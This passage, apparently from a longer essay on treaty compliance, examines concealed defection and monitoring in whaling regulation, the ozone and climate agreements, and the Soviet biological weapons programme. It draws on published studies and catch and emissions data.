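The fleets reported more fin whales than they killed, possibly to make the reported catch match the amount of oil and meat they produced.

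Two Soviet fleets killed about 25,000 humpbacks in the Antarctic in two seasons, from 1959 to 1961. The population crashed as a result, and shore stations in Australia and New Zealand closed because too few whales were left to hunt. The whalers there could not prove that Soviet catches were the cause.

Moscow set the fleets' production targets without regard to the number of whales. Crews that met them earned bonuses of 25% to 60% of their salary, and a good year's catch often became the next year's target. In 1966 inspectors on the *Dalniy Vostok* fleet recorded that 73% of its catch broke the rules, and the fleet still missed its target. Soviet scientists had already warned in a 1962 report that three humpback stocks were almost wiped out. Reciprocity would probably have been a weak deterrent even if other countries had detected the Soviet violations quickly, because Soviet planners were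 already ignoring the loss of their own future catches.

False reports also led the commission to make a bad rule. Soviet whalers in the North Pacific killed large numbers of female sperm whales below the minimum length of 11.6 metres, then reported many of them as larger males. The commission concluded that whalers were taking too many males, so it lowered the minimum to 9.2 metres to encourage them to hunt the smaller females, which were already badly depleted. Concealment thus did more harm than the extra catch alone, because the honest members used the false figures to decide how to protect the whales.

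### Suspicion without an accusation

Other governments suspected some of this. At meetings in Norway in 1960, whaling companies and officials complained that the Soviet Union seemed to regard the convention merely as a way to restrict its competitors. Norway did not make the charge at the IWC because it feared the Soviet Union would withdraw.

There was also physical evidence of false reporting. Biologists used to fire numbered tags into whales to track their movements. Soviet fleets returned two tags that had been fired into humpbacks and reported finding them in a sperm whale and a fin whale. Three scientists appointed by the commission to assess the stocks found the Soviet data so erratic that they ignored most of it. Nobody seems to have guessed how large the hidden catch was.

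The other members kept the Soviet Union in the treaty by staying quiet, but gained little restraint in return. In 1970–71, the three Soviet Antarctic fleets had a quota of less than 1,000 blue whale units and took about 2,400. They also took 6,742 sperm whales, which the quota did not cover.

In the mid-1950s, Norway proposed putting international observers on whaling ships, but the commission took about 17 years to do so. The Soviet Union first said observers would be useless while some whaling countries were outside the convention. Later it insisted on settling national shares first, and at one stage it would accept observers only from communist countries. Japan often helped the Soviet Union delay.

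The catches became public after the Soviet Union had collapsed. *Soviet Illegal Whaling*, by Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, dates the disclosure to November 1993, when the Russian biologist Alexey Yablokov addressed a conference on marine mammals. The foreword to *The Truth About Soviet Whaling*, a memoir by the Soviet whale scientist Alfred Berzin, describes Yablokov's speech to 1,500 scientists as a national confession.

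### Japan's improbably large whales

Nobody has published secret records of this kind from Japan's factory fleets. *Stretching the truth* (Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2016) compares Japan's reports with the true records of one Soviet fleet, the *Yuri Dolgorukiy*. Female sperm whales seldom reached the minimum length of 11.6 metres, so fleets that hunted them had a strong incentive to exaggerate their lengths. The table covers females killed in the Southern Hemisphere.

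| | Females killed, 1960–71 | Of legal length | 11.6 metres or longer, after 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, as reported | 5,799 | 5,686 (98%) | 9.1% |
| *Yuri Dolgorukiy*, true records | 5,536 | 153 (2.8%) | 4.1% |

Japan also reported that 88.5% of the females it caught measured between 11.6 and 12.0 metres, but lengths in a natural population vary far more. Neither location nor choice of prey explains the gap, because the fleets hunted females in the same latitudes and Soviet crews wanted the largest animals, which contributed most to their production targets.

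An even closer comparison comes from the North Pacific, where Japanese and Soviet ships were hunting in the same area in August 1969 (Ivashchenko and Clapham 2015, *What's the catch?*). Japan reported that 454 of its 461 females were of legal length. The Soviet fleet *Slava* took 250 females there that month, of which only eight were legal according to its internal records.

The evidence that Japan falsified lengths is therefore strong, although the method can't show whether it also left some whales out of its reports entirely. The share of large females in Japan's reports fell sharply after observers arrived in 1972, which Clapham and Ivashchenko treat as further evidence of falsification. But the lower size limit took effect the same year, so whalers no longer had any reason to report an 11-metre whale as 11.6 metres long. The presence of observers may therefore explain only part of the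 improvement in accuracy.

Observers did more to change Soviet conduct. The largest illegal catches ended in 1972, but some cheating continued. Soviet ships carried Japanese observers, and Japanese ships carried Soviet ones. The Soviet Union was selling whale meat to Japan at the time, and Ivashchenko and Clapham report that some Japanese observers knew about illegal catches and went along with them. According to Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought*, Soviet whalers illegally killed at least 17 blue whales in the first year of the scheme. The whalers would radio ahead so the crew could distract the observer for the half hour it took to cut up the whale.

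### The moratorium and its exemptions

By the 1970s many countries had given up whaling, and campaigners had turned public opinion in several of them against it. Hurd describes in *Almost Saving Whales* how states opposed to whaling joined the IWC to shift its majority. In 1982 the enlarged commission voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. Members intended the moratorium to last only while stocks recovered and biologists worked out what catches the whales could sustain.

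Only a few countries had to give up much under the ban, and most of the others gave up nothing. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union lodged objections, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024), so the ban did not bind them. Iceland did not object in 1982, but it left the commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation that it uses much like an objection.

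The IWC's *Total catches* records the legal basis of each hunt. The table adds up its figures for four years, counting each Antarctic season under the year it began. The last column before the total is mostly hunting by indigenous communities, which the commission permits.

| Year | Under objection | Research permits | Aboriginal and other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 6,176 | 185 | 366 | 6,727 |
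| 1987 | 1,182 | 373 | 301 | 1,856 |
| 1988 | 0 | 348 | 321 | 669 |
| 2005 | 639 | 1,282 | 398 | 2,319 |

Catches fell by 90% in two years, even though the countries that took most of the whales were legally free to continue. Catches then more than tripled by 2005, as Norway resumed hunting under its objection and Japan expanded its research programme. Japan had seldom used research permits before the ban. WWF's *IWC 61 Whaling Facts/Figures* reports 840 whales killed under such permits in the 31 years before the moratorium, and 8,715 Antarctic minke whales alone in roughly the first two decades after it.

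### American pressure

The United States could penalise whaling countries through their fisheries. Under a 1971 law, the president may ban fish imports from a country that undermines a conservation agreement. Under a 1979 law, a country that undermined the IWC would also automatically lose at least half of its fishing quota in American waters.

Japanese fleets caught hundreds of thousands of tonnes of fish a year off Alaska, worth far more than the whales. In 1984 Japan agreed to withdraw its objection to the moratorium and end commercial whaling by 1988, and the United States agreed not to cut Japan's fishing quota. The United States did penalise the Soviet Union in 1985, and Soviet whaling ended two years later, partly because the last Soviet fleet was also expensive to run. Norway suspended its commercial hunt after the 1987 season under a similar threat.

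This pressure had worked partly because Japan valued its access to Alaskan fish. But the United States was already transferring those fish to its own fleets, and by 1988 Japan had almost no quota left to lose. Japan began hunting in the Antarctic under research permits in the 1987–88 season. The fur seal convention had avoided this loss of leverage through yearly payments.

The threat to ban imports remained, but presidents were reluctant to carry it out against allies. When Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993, the Clinton administration formally found that Norway was undermining the IWC, then decided against sanctions.

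### A failed compromise, a lawsuit and an exit

Countries that supported whaling also recruited new members. Neither side could then reach the three-quarters majority needed to repeal the moratorium or close its loopholes.

Diplomats tried to end the deadlock at the commission's 2010 meeting in Agadir, Morocco. Under their plan, whaling countries would give up their exemptions, accept catch limits below their current catches, and agree to a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic. In return, the IWC would make some commercial whaling legal again. Campaigners on both sides objected, and the plan failed.

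Hurd argues that opponents of whaling refused the plan because they cared about whether whaling was legal, as well as how many whales died. The plan would have reduced the catch but raised the legal limit from zero. Negotiators cannot settle a question of principle by choosing a number between two positions. The opponents may also have had a practical reason to refuse, since the plan would have replaced a clear ban with limits that depended on honest reporting, which the commission had failed to secure before.

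Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in March 2014 that the permits for Japan's Antarctic whaling programme were not "for purposes of scientific research". The court accepted that the programme broadly involved science, but found that Japan had not justified its design, including the number of whales it planned to kill. Ivashchenko and Clapham read the ruling more broadly, as confirmation that Japan was trying to get around the moratorium. Japan cancelled the next season's Antarctic kill, then returned with a new programme and a smaller planned catch.

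In 2018 the IWC rejected a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial whaling again, and that December Japan announced it would leave. Since its exit took effect in mid-2019, Japan has hunted whales commercially, but only in its own waters and exclusive economic zone, an area Hakai Magazine puts at 4.47 million square kilometres.

This exit reduced the number of whales Japan killed. As a member, Japan had relied on research permits to hunt on the high seas. Outside the convention it could no longer use them as legal cover, and it stopped whaling in the Antarctic. It took 294 whales in 2023, compared with 1,243 in 2005. Japan also says it calculates catch limits by the IWC's method, according to documents listed in the Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Whaling Affairs*. Leaving a treaty does not always reduce restraint, especially when a member was already using its exemptions heavily.

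### Whaling in 2026

The most recent figures come from different years:

| Whaling country or group | Recent catch | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 418 in 2026 | Objection to the moratorium |
| Japan | 294 in 2023 | Outside the convention |
| Iceland | 24 in 2023, none in 2024 or 2025 | Reservation to the moratorium |
| Indigenous communities | 369 in 2023 | Permitted by the IWC |

The Norwegian figure is from Marine Connection, a campaign group, and the indigenous total is from Statista's *Whaling No End in Sight*, which uses IWC data. Marine Connection's count for Japan's 2026 season, which runs until November, is incomplete. It includes 24 fin whales, a species Japan added to its commercial hunt in 2024.

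Norwegian whalers took about a quarter of their government's 2026 quota of 1,641 minke whales. In 2025, they took 428 of the 1,406 allowed. EIA, another campaign group, attributes the shortfall to a lack of economic incentive to hunt more.

The commission met in Hobart, Australia, from 27 September to 2 October 2026. Antigua and Barbuda, with four other countries, proposed a resolution that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026), from the news site Mongabay, reports that supporters withdrew it on the last day. Even if the resolution had passed, ending the moratorium would have required a separate three-quarters majority vote.

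The other side's main proposal, a South Atlantic whale sanctuary, fell four votes short of the same threshold, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*. Its sponsors have sought the sanctuary since the late 1990s. Greenpeace complained that Finland and Luxembourg, which support the sanctuary, had not attended. Members did agree on resolutions about stranded whales and collisions with ships. Iceland's government has said it will introduce a bill next spring that could permanently end commercial whaling in its waters.

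### Did the ban end most whaling?

Hurd calls the regulation of whaling a tremendous success, even though the commission responsible for it barely functions. The deadlock helps preserve that success because repealing the ban requires a three-quarters majority, as passing it did, so a minority of just over a quarter can block repeal.

Another explanation, which gives the commission less credit, is that whales became scarce and demand for whale products fell. According to the science magazine Inverse, the world catch peaked at 91,783 in 1964, with Soviet fleets taking about 40% of it. By 1986, the ban's first full year, the catch had fallen 93% to 6,727. Cheaper vegetable oils had replaced whale oil in many products, and fleets had shut down as the large species became scarce. The commission deserves some credit because it tightened its limits and protected some species during those years,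 but it usually acted after a stock had collapsed.

Catches fell a second time after 1986, by nine-tenths within two years. Scarcity can't explain this drop, because most of the whales killed in 1986 were minkes, which were still numerous. The whaling countries also wanted to continue, which is why they had objected to the ban. The moratorium and American pressure are the best explanation for the drop, which spared about 6,000 whales a year at first.

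Some of that saving was later lost. EIA's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024) estimates that Japan, Norway and Iceland killed more than 44,000 whales between 1986 and August 2024. That averages roughly 1,150 a year, which is still well below the 1986 level.

Weak demand probably limits whaling more than the ban does today. Norway can legally hunt whales but leaves most of its quota unused, and Hurd notes that whaling in Japan, Norway and Iceland has depended on subsidies. The moratorium may still discourage other countries from starting, but nobody can count the hunts it may have prevented.

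| | Soviet fleets, 1948 to the 1970s | Objections and research permits | Japan's exit in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What was the defection?** | Concealed breaches of almost every rule | Legal exemptions, one of which a court found Japan had misused | Lawful withdrawal |
| **How did others find out?** | They had suspicions, but proof came only in the 1990s | Governments reported their catches | Japan announced it |
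| **What did they do?** | Kept quiet, and introduced observers after long delays | Threatened sanctions, negotiated and sued | Kept the ban without Japan |
| **Did cooperation last?** | The limits failed and stocks collapsed | It held, but with gaps | It held, and Japan killed fewer whales |

The moratorium has survived open defection for 40 years, but it was not a severe test of cooperation for most members, because they had no whaling industry to revive and lost nothing to the remaining hunts. Cooperation was harder to sustain under the earlier catch limits, and it failed, when every whaling country was competing for the same animals.

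A zero limit is also much easier to check than a quota. Under the old rules, an inspector had to measure each whale and count the day's catch. When all commercial whaling is illegal, a factory ship at work is enough to show a violation, unless its government claims an exemption. If the IWC allowed commercial whaling again, catches would again be hard to check. Japan and Norway have set up DNA registers of legally caught whales, which could expose illegal meat on sale. But Ivashchenko and Clapham reported that, as of 2014, both countries refused to let outsiders check the registers.

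## Ozone and climate: two agreements with different incentives

Whaling governments could hide catches for decades because nobody else counted them independently. Emissions of long-lived gases are harder to hide because the gases mix through the whole atmosphere, where scientists can measure them and check the results against government reports. Largely the same states have tried to control both the long-lived gases that destroy the ozone layer and those that warm the climate. They have nearly stopped making the worst ozone-destroying chemicals, but greenhouse gas emissions are about as high as they have ever been.

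### Why every country joined the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once widely used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. Sunlight breaks them apart high in the atmosphere, releasing chlorine that destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. About two dozen governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Members later agreed to phase them out completely, by 1996 in richer countries and 2010 in poorer ones. The protocol now has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations.

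The Montreal Protocol also required a lot of its member countries. Global emissions of CFC-11, used mainly in foam, fell by about 85%, from a peak of about 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s to 54,000 a year between 2002 and 2012, according to *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018). Most of the remaining emissions leaked from old products.

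Large rich countries had reason to act even if nobody else did. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol's cuts would cost the United States $21 billion. It put the benefits, mostly fewer deaths from skin cancer, at about $1.4 trillion if the United States cut alone and $3.6 trillion if the other parties cut too. Even the smaller benefit was more than 60 times the cost, so cutting alone could have been worthwhile even if the estimate was badly wrong. This is like a cost *c* below 1 in Barrett's 100-country example, at which a country restrains itself whatever the others do. The United States had banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, nine years before the treaty.

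Substitutes kept the cost of phasing out CFCs low. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, endorsed international limits in 1986 and expected to sell the replacements. Electronics firms found they could clean many circuit boards with water, or not clean them at all. The treaty probably also lowered the cost, since companies had little reason to develop more expensive substitutes until they expected governments to restrict CFCs.

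Poorer countries had less to gain because skin cancer is rarer among people with darker skin, and their governments wanted citizens to be able to afford refrigerators. China and India stayed out at first, although the protocol gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the richer members set up the Multilateral Fund to pay the added cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

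Members also restricted trade with non-members. They stopped buying CFCs from them, then stopped selling CFCs to them, and later banned imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A non-member could avoid these bans by proving that it met the protocol's limits. As membership grew, non-members had fewer places to buy the chemicals or sell their goods, which is the tipping effect in the membership models. South Korea, a large exporter of appliances, joined in 1992. The bans also discouraged manufacturers from moving CFC production to countries outside the treaty.

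Two of the Montreal Protocol's rules also helped. Under a minimum-participation clause, it took effect only once at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled had ratified it. A two-thirds majority of members can tighten the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers and, unlike members of the whaling commission, the others have no right to object. Countries still have to ratify any amendment that adds new chemicals.

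Some members openly missed their deadlines. In 1995 Russia and several of its neighbours said they could not end CFC use by 1996. The other parties restricted Russia's CFC exports while donors paid to close its CFC factories, and Russian production ended in 2000.

### CFC-11: a breach that showed up in the air

Ultraviolet light in the stratosphere destroys about 1.7% of the world's CFC-11 each year, so its concentration would have fallen at that rate if nobody had released any more. Montzka and colleagues found that it fell by 0.85% a year from 2002 to 2012, because old foam was still leaking. From mid-2015 to mid-2017 it fell by only 0.4% a year, even though governments had reported almost no production since 2006.

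Other measurements pointed to new emissions. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the Northern Hemisphere, where most industry is, and the Southern Hemisphere had grown by 50%. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, autumn air with more CFC-11 also contained more of other industrial gases, which came largely from eastern Asia. This pattern had not appeared before 2012.

The increase was 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, by the simplest calculation. Montzka and colleagues cautioned that changes in air circulation might account for up to half of it. They thought old foam was an unlikely source, because the share leaking each year would have had to double over 15 years. The best explanation was unreported new production.

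Measurements from Hawaii are taken too far from Asia to show which province emissions come from. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used data from closer stations, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. The researchers explained in an article for Dialogue Earth that they used weather data to simulate how plumes of pollution would have travelled, then looked for the emissions that best matched the measurements. Eastern China was releasing about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from around Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise, and the researchers could not locate the rest from these stations' data.

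Reporters and the campaign group EIA had meanwhile found signs that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11. China inspected factories in 2018 and 2019, closed some illegal plants and announced tougher checks. Later estimates, in thousands of tonnes of CFC-11 a year, show how quickly emissions fell:

| | 2008–2012 | During the breach | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 56 | 69 (2014–2018) | 52 |
| Eastern China | 7 | 15 (2014–2017) | 5 |

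Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019 alone. Exposure probably explains only part of the drop. Emissions of two chemicals associated with making CFC-11 had fallen in eastern China a year or two before CFC-11 emissions did, so some producers may have stopped before the first findings were published in May 2018. Chinese inspectors also found far less illegal production than the air measurements implied.

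The breach had lasted about five years by the time scientists published evidence of it. Much of the illegal CFC-11 is still in foam and will leak out for decades; one estimate puts the amount between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes. But cooperation survived the delay, because other countries had little to gain by going back to CFCs in retaliation. They had already adopted substitutes, and more CFCs would have damaged the ozone layer that protects them too.

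### HFC-23: a gap that scientists found but governments have not closed

The Montreal Protocol now also covers part of the climate problem. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but trap a lot of heat. Under the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which more than 160 countries have ratified, members are reducing their use of HFCs. Members must also destroy, as far as practicable, the HFC-23 that forms as waste when factories make the refrigerant HCFC-22. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-23 warms the planet as much as 14,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

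China and India make most of the world's HCFC-22, and both began programmes to destroy the waste gas, HFC-23, before the amendment took effect. In *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020) calculated that global emissions should have fallen by 87% between 2014 and 2017, but found that they rose.

*Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (Adam, Western and colleagues, 2024) compares official reports with air measurements. The figures below are for 2021, in thousands of tonnes.

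| | Reported emissions | Estimate from air measurements |
|---|---|---|
| World | 2.8 | 15.5 |
| China | 1.1 | About 4.6 from the east alone |
| Russia | 1.1 | None, because no station is close enough |
| India | 0 | None, because no station is close enough |

The difference between reported and measured world emissions of HFC-23 has about the same effect on the climate as 190 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. China had reported destroying 99.8% of the HFC-23 from its HCFC-22 plants since 2018, yet emissions from eastern China in 2021–2023 were close to their 2015 level. Adam and colleagues looked for other sources, such as the manufacture of fluorine-based plastics, but these explained only a small part of the difference. They acknowledged that other factory processes might produce more HFC-23 than is known, so the evidence for false reporting is strong but not conclusive.

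Global emissions fell by 19% between 2019 and 2023, mostly because of reductions in eastern China. But the gap between reported and measured emissions was still large in 2023, although scientists had been publishing evidence of it since 2020. Independent monitoring can therefore reveal that reports are wrong without leading anyone to correct them. Eastern China accounts for only about a third of the gap, and other governments can hardly put pressure on a country whose emissions no monitoring station can detect. A factory also gains nothing by destroying the gas unless someone pays or compels it to. Banning trade with countries outside the agreement does not help, because the factories are in member countries and release the gas rather than sell it.

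The protocol still allows companies to make CFCs as raw material for other chemicals, so a trace of CFCs in the air does not by itself prove a violation. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* (2024) infers that some of this production also goes unreported.

### Why Kyoto's penalties did not bind

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol limited industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012 to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels. Poorer countries, including China and India, had no limits. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against joining any such treaty that exempted them, and President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001.

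To take effect, the Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by countries that produced 55% of the industrialised world's carbon dioxide emissions. Without the United States, it could reach that share only with Russia. The minimum-participation rule gave Russia a near-veto. Russia ratified in 2004, after the EU had agreed to support its application to join the WTO.

A member that exceeded its limit was supposed to make up the excess in the next period, plus an additional 30%. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes too much would have to cut an extra 130 million tonnes later. But governments had not yet agreed on limits for that period, so the country could insist on a limit 130 million tonnes higher, or refuse to accept one at all. The penalty also had no legal force, because members never adopted the amendment needed to make it binding.

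Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but by 2011 they were well above it. Its environment minister said that complying would cost about C$14 billion. In December 2011 Canada gave a year's notice, and it left before anyone could apply the penalty for missing its target. Japan, Russia and New Zealand stayed in the protocol but refused limits for 2013 to 2020. The amendment that set those limits entered into force on the last day of that period.

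Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in 2016 that all 36 countries that took part fully in Kyoto's first period had nevertheless met their limits, nine of them by buying credits from elsewhere. Several former communist countries complied without effort because their heavy industry had collapsed after 1990. In *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations* (2012), Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated that the commitments lowered emissions within member countries by about 7% but did not reduce the emissions from what those countries consumed, because they imported more carbon-intensive goods. Kyoto had no trade measures like Montreal's to prevent this.

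### What Paris gave up to bring everyone in

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each government chooses its own target. It must submit a new one every five years and report on its progress, but it has no legal duty to meet the target. A committee can offer help and ask questions, but can't impose penalties. Harstad describes the change as a move from top-down to bottom-up bargaining, and uses it to compare deep but narrow agreements with broad but shallow ones. Nearly every country joined, including China, India and, at first, the United States.

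The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) measures each year how far the pledges fall short. In its October 2026 report, it estimates that emissions would have to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035 to keep peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C and bring it back to 1.5°C by 2100. The latest pledges would reduce emissions by 11% to 15% if governments fully carried them out, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). That leaves a gap of 16 billion tonnes in 2035, or 6 billion tonnes if the goal is to keep warming below 2°C, according to UNEP's summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

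Governments have also been late to set new targets. Only 60 parties, which produce about 63% of emissions, had submitted or announced them by the September 2025 deadline, according to Health Policy Watch. A year later, about two-thirds of countries had done so. China aims to cut emissions by only 7% to 10% from their peak by 2035, whatever that peak turns out to be. The laboratory finding that review changes pledges more than contributions may make this system look more effective than it is, since many governments have been slow to revise even their pledges.

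### What other countries did when the United States left

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Donald Trump announced the first exit in June 2017, but it took effect only in November 2020, and Joe Biden reversed it within months. The second took effect on 27 January 2026. In 2027, the United States is also due to leave the 1992 UN climate convention, the parent treaty of both Kyoto and Paris, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026).

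No other country has followed. André Corrêa do Lago, the Brazilian diplomat who presided over the 2025 climate conference, said in November 2026 that no other country had left the Paris Agreement or asked to leave the convention, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *COP30 fortaleceu multilateralismo, diz Corrêa do Lago* (2026). He has an interest in presenting his conference as a success, but exits are public and easy to check. During his 2018 campaign, Jair Bolsonaro threatened to take Brazil out of the agreement, and Argentina recalled its negotiators from the 2024 conference, but both countries stayed. Nicaragua and Syria joined after Trump first announced a US withdrawal.

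Pledges are a better test than membership, which requires almost nothing of governments. According to PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025), the 2025 edition of UNEP's report projected warming of 2.3–2.5°C by 2100 if governments fulfilled their pledges. The 2026 edition projects 2.6°C. In NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026), co-author Anne Olhoff attributed the increase to the American withdrawal and to upward revisions of past emissions. UNEP had expected the withdrawal to add about 0.1°C, according to Eos. Neither explanation involves other governments weakening their pledges, but those governments have not promised enough to make up for the American share.

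Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that the gap between what governments have pledged and what their policies would achieve narrowed in 2026, but largely because UNEP stopped counting the American pledge.

World emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes, too close to the 2024 figure for UNEP to say whether they rose or fell. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes, far more than any other country's. Emissions also rose in China and Indonesia but fell in India, Russia and the EU. These figures are preliminary, and one year is too short to show how governments responded to an exit, because energy policies take years to affect emissions.

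Researchers have tried to isolate the effect of an American exit with models and surveys. Mario Larch and Joschka Wanner's *The consequences of non-participation in the Paris Agreement* (2024) simulates world trade with every country except the United States meeting its pledge. More than a third of the planned global emissions reduction is lost. Most of the loss is the missing American cut, and the rest comes from polluting activity shifting to the United States. The model keeps other governments' pledges fixed, so it can't show whether they would weaken them in response.

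Håkon Sælen and colleagues modelled how other countries might react in *How US withdrawal might influence cooperation under the Paris climate agreement* (2020). In their model, the damage depended mainly on how strongly governments matched one another's promises and cuts. If they matched strongly, the withdrawal would eventually raise emissions more in other countries than in the United States. Liam Beiser-McGrath and Thomas Bernauer found little sign of such matching among ordinary people. In 2019 survey experiments in the United States and China, hearing that other countries had failed to meet their commitments did not undermine support for the Paris Agreement. Governments may still react more strongly than their citizens, but the record since 2017 looks more like weak matching than strong.

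Repeated exits may do more damage to the credibility of the United States' own promises. The country has sent no official delegation to the last two annual climate conferences. Reuters' *US Democrats raise hopes of climate comeback at COP31 despite Trump stance* (2026) reports that Democratic politicians at the November 2026 conference promised a return, but that one of them, Yassamin Ansari, acknowledged her party had told partners the first exit was an aberration. Other governments now have good reason to discount any American pledge that extends beyond the next election.

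### Cost, numbers or enforcement

| | CFC-11 | HFC-23 | Kyoto | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What was the defection?** | Concealed production | Probably releasing gas reported as destroyed | The United States stayed out, and Canada withdrew | The United States withdrew twice |
| **How did others find out?** | Air measurements | Air measurements | Governments announced it | Washington announced it |
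| **What did they do?** | Traced the source, and China closed plants | Had not closed the gap by 2023 | Continued without them, then replaced the treaty | Stayed in, but did not make up the difference |
| **Did cooperation last?** | It held | The treaty held, but this rule did not work well | It shrank | Participation held, but it remains shallow |

The number of polluters helps explain why cooperation went better on ozone than on climate. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, whereas almost every business and household uses fossil fuels. On ozone, governments therefore had fewer opponents to overcome or compensate, and fewer factories to monitor. The number of states can't explain the difference, because both problems involve nearly every country. The G20 economies also produce about three-quarters of greenhouse gas emissions, so a fairly small group could make most of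 the cuts.

Cost explains more of the difference between the two agreements. The United States expected to gain many times what it spent on replacing CFCs, even if it acted alone. In Nordhaus's climate model, however, joining a club with a $25 carbon price would cost the United States more than three times what it saved in climate damage. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that many countries' early CFC cuts went beyond what the protocol required and were consistent with each country acting in its own interest. If so, part of Montreal's success came less from cooperation than from interests that already aligned. Self-interest has had some of the same effect in climate policy. Although the Paris Agreement has no penalties, solar and wind power have spread faster than even optimistic forecasts, and emissions have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016, compared with 1.7% before.

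A low cost does not always secure cooperation. Burning HFC-23 is one of the cheapest known ways to reduce greenhouse gas emissions, yet factories seem to release most of the gas. Who pays and whether anyone checks the factories matter more here than the total cost to the country.

The effect of the Montreal Protocol's trade measures is hard to isolate. Members rarely had to use them, which would be true whether the threat worked or was unnecessary. The largest producers had strong reasons to join without the threat, and China and India joined when they faced it but were also offered funding. The measures probably mattered most for countries like South Korea, which had export industries to protect. The Kigali Amendment also bans trade in HFCs with non-parties, but only from 2033, and more than 160 countries ratified it long before then. They may have anticipated the ban or simply found the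 limits affordable.

The EU has started a partial test of trade measures for climate. Since January 2026, importers have owed a charge on the carbon emitted in making products such as steel, cement and aluminium, less any carbon price paid abroad. Turkey, which sells a lot of these goods to the EU, passed a law in 2025 to set up a carbon market. The charge covers only a few industries and does not depend on whether a country belongs to the Paris Agreement, so it is much weaker than the Montreal Protocol's trade bans. It still gives exporting governments a reason to tax the carbon themselves rather than let the EU collect the money.

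## Arms control: concealed programmes and open withdrawal

A state that keeps an arms control agreement while a rival secretly arms may lose a war. A country that breaks an ozone or fishing treaty also gains at the others' expense, but it doesn't gain weapons to use against them.

The more a state could lose this way, the more confident it must be that its rival will comply. Suppose holding back is worth 3 to a state if its rival also holds back, and arming is worth 1 whatever the rival does.

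| What the state gets if it holds back and the rival secretly arms | Highest chance of cheating at which holding back still pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
| −17 | 10% |
| −97 | 2% |

In the last row, a government would do better to refuse a treaty even if it were 95% sure its rival would comply. Inspections can make such a treaty possible if they discourage secret arming or expose it before it becomes dangerous.

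### The Soviet germ weapons programme

The United States announced in November 1969 that it would give up biological weapons, and then destroyed its stockpiles. Britain proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the British draft included a ban on research and a right to inspect sites, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

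At the end of 1971, while diplomats were finishing the treaty text, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme. The programme came to include 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, many of them under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At least seven or eight plants could have made thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to. The military had tested 13 agents by 1990. Its bombers could deliver them to places such as Europe and China but not to the continental United States.

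Fear of American cheating could explain the decision, and American agencies had given Moscow some grounds for that fear. After 1969 they used a double agent to spread the false story that the United States was secretly continuing its programme, and they stopped only in 1971. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that the story did not influence the decision. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) points to scientists who stressed the military uses of genetic engineering to win support for their backward field. The documents that could settle the question are still secret.

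In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States suspected the cause, but Moscow blamed tainted meat. Other members of the convention had no right to inspect and could take a complaint only to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Detailed evidence came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the main institutes, defected to Britain. By then the convention had been in force for 14 years. With the payoffs used earlier for repeated games, punishment delayed that long would deter only a state with a δ of at least 0.95.

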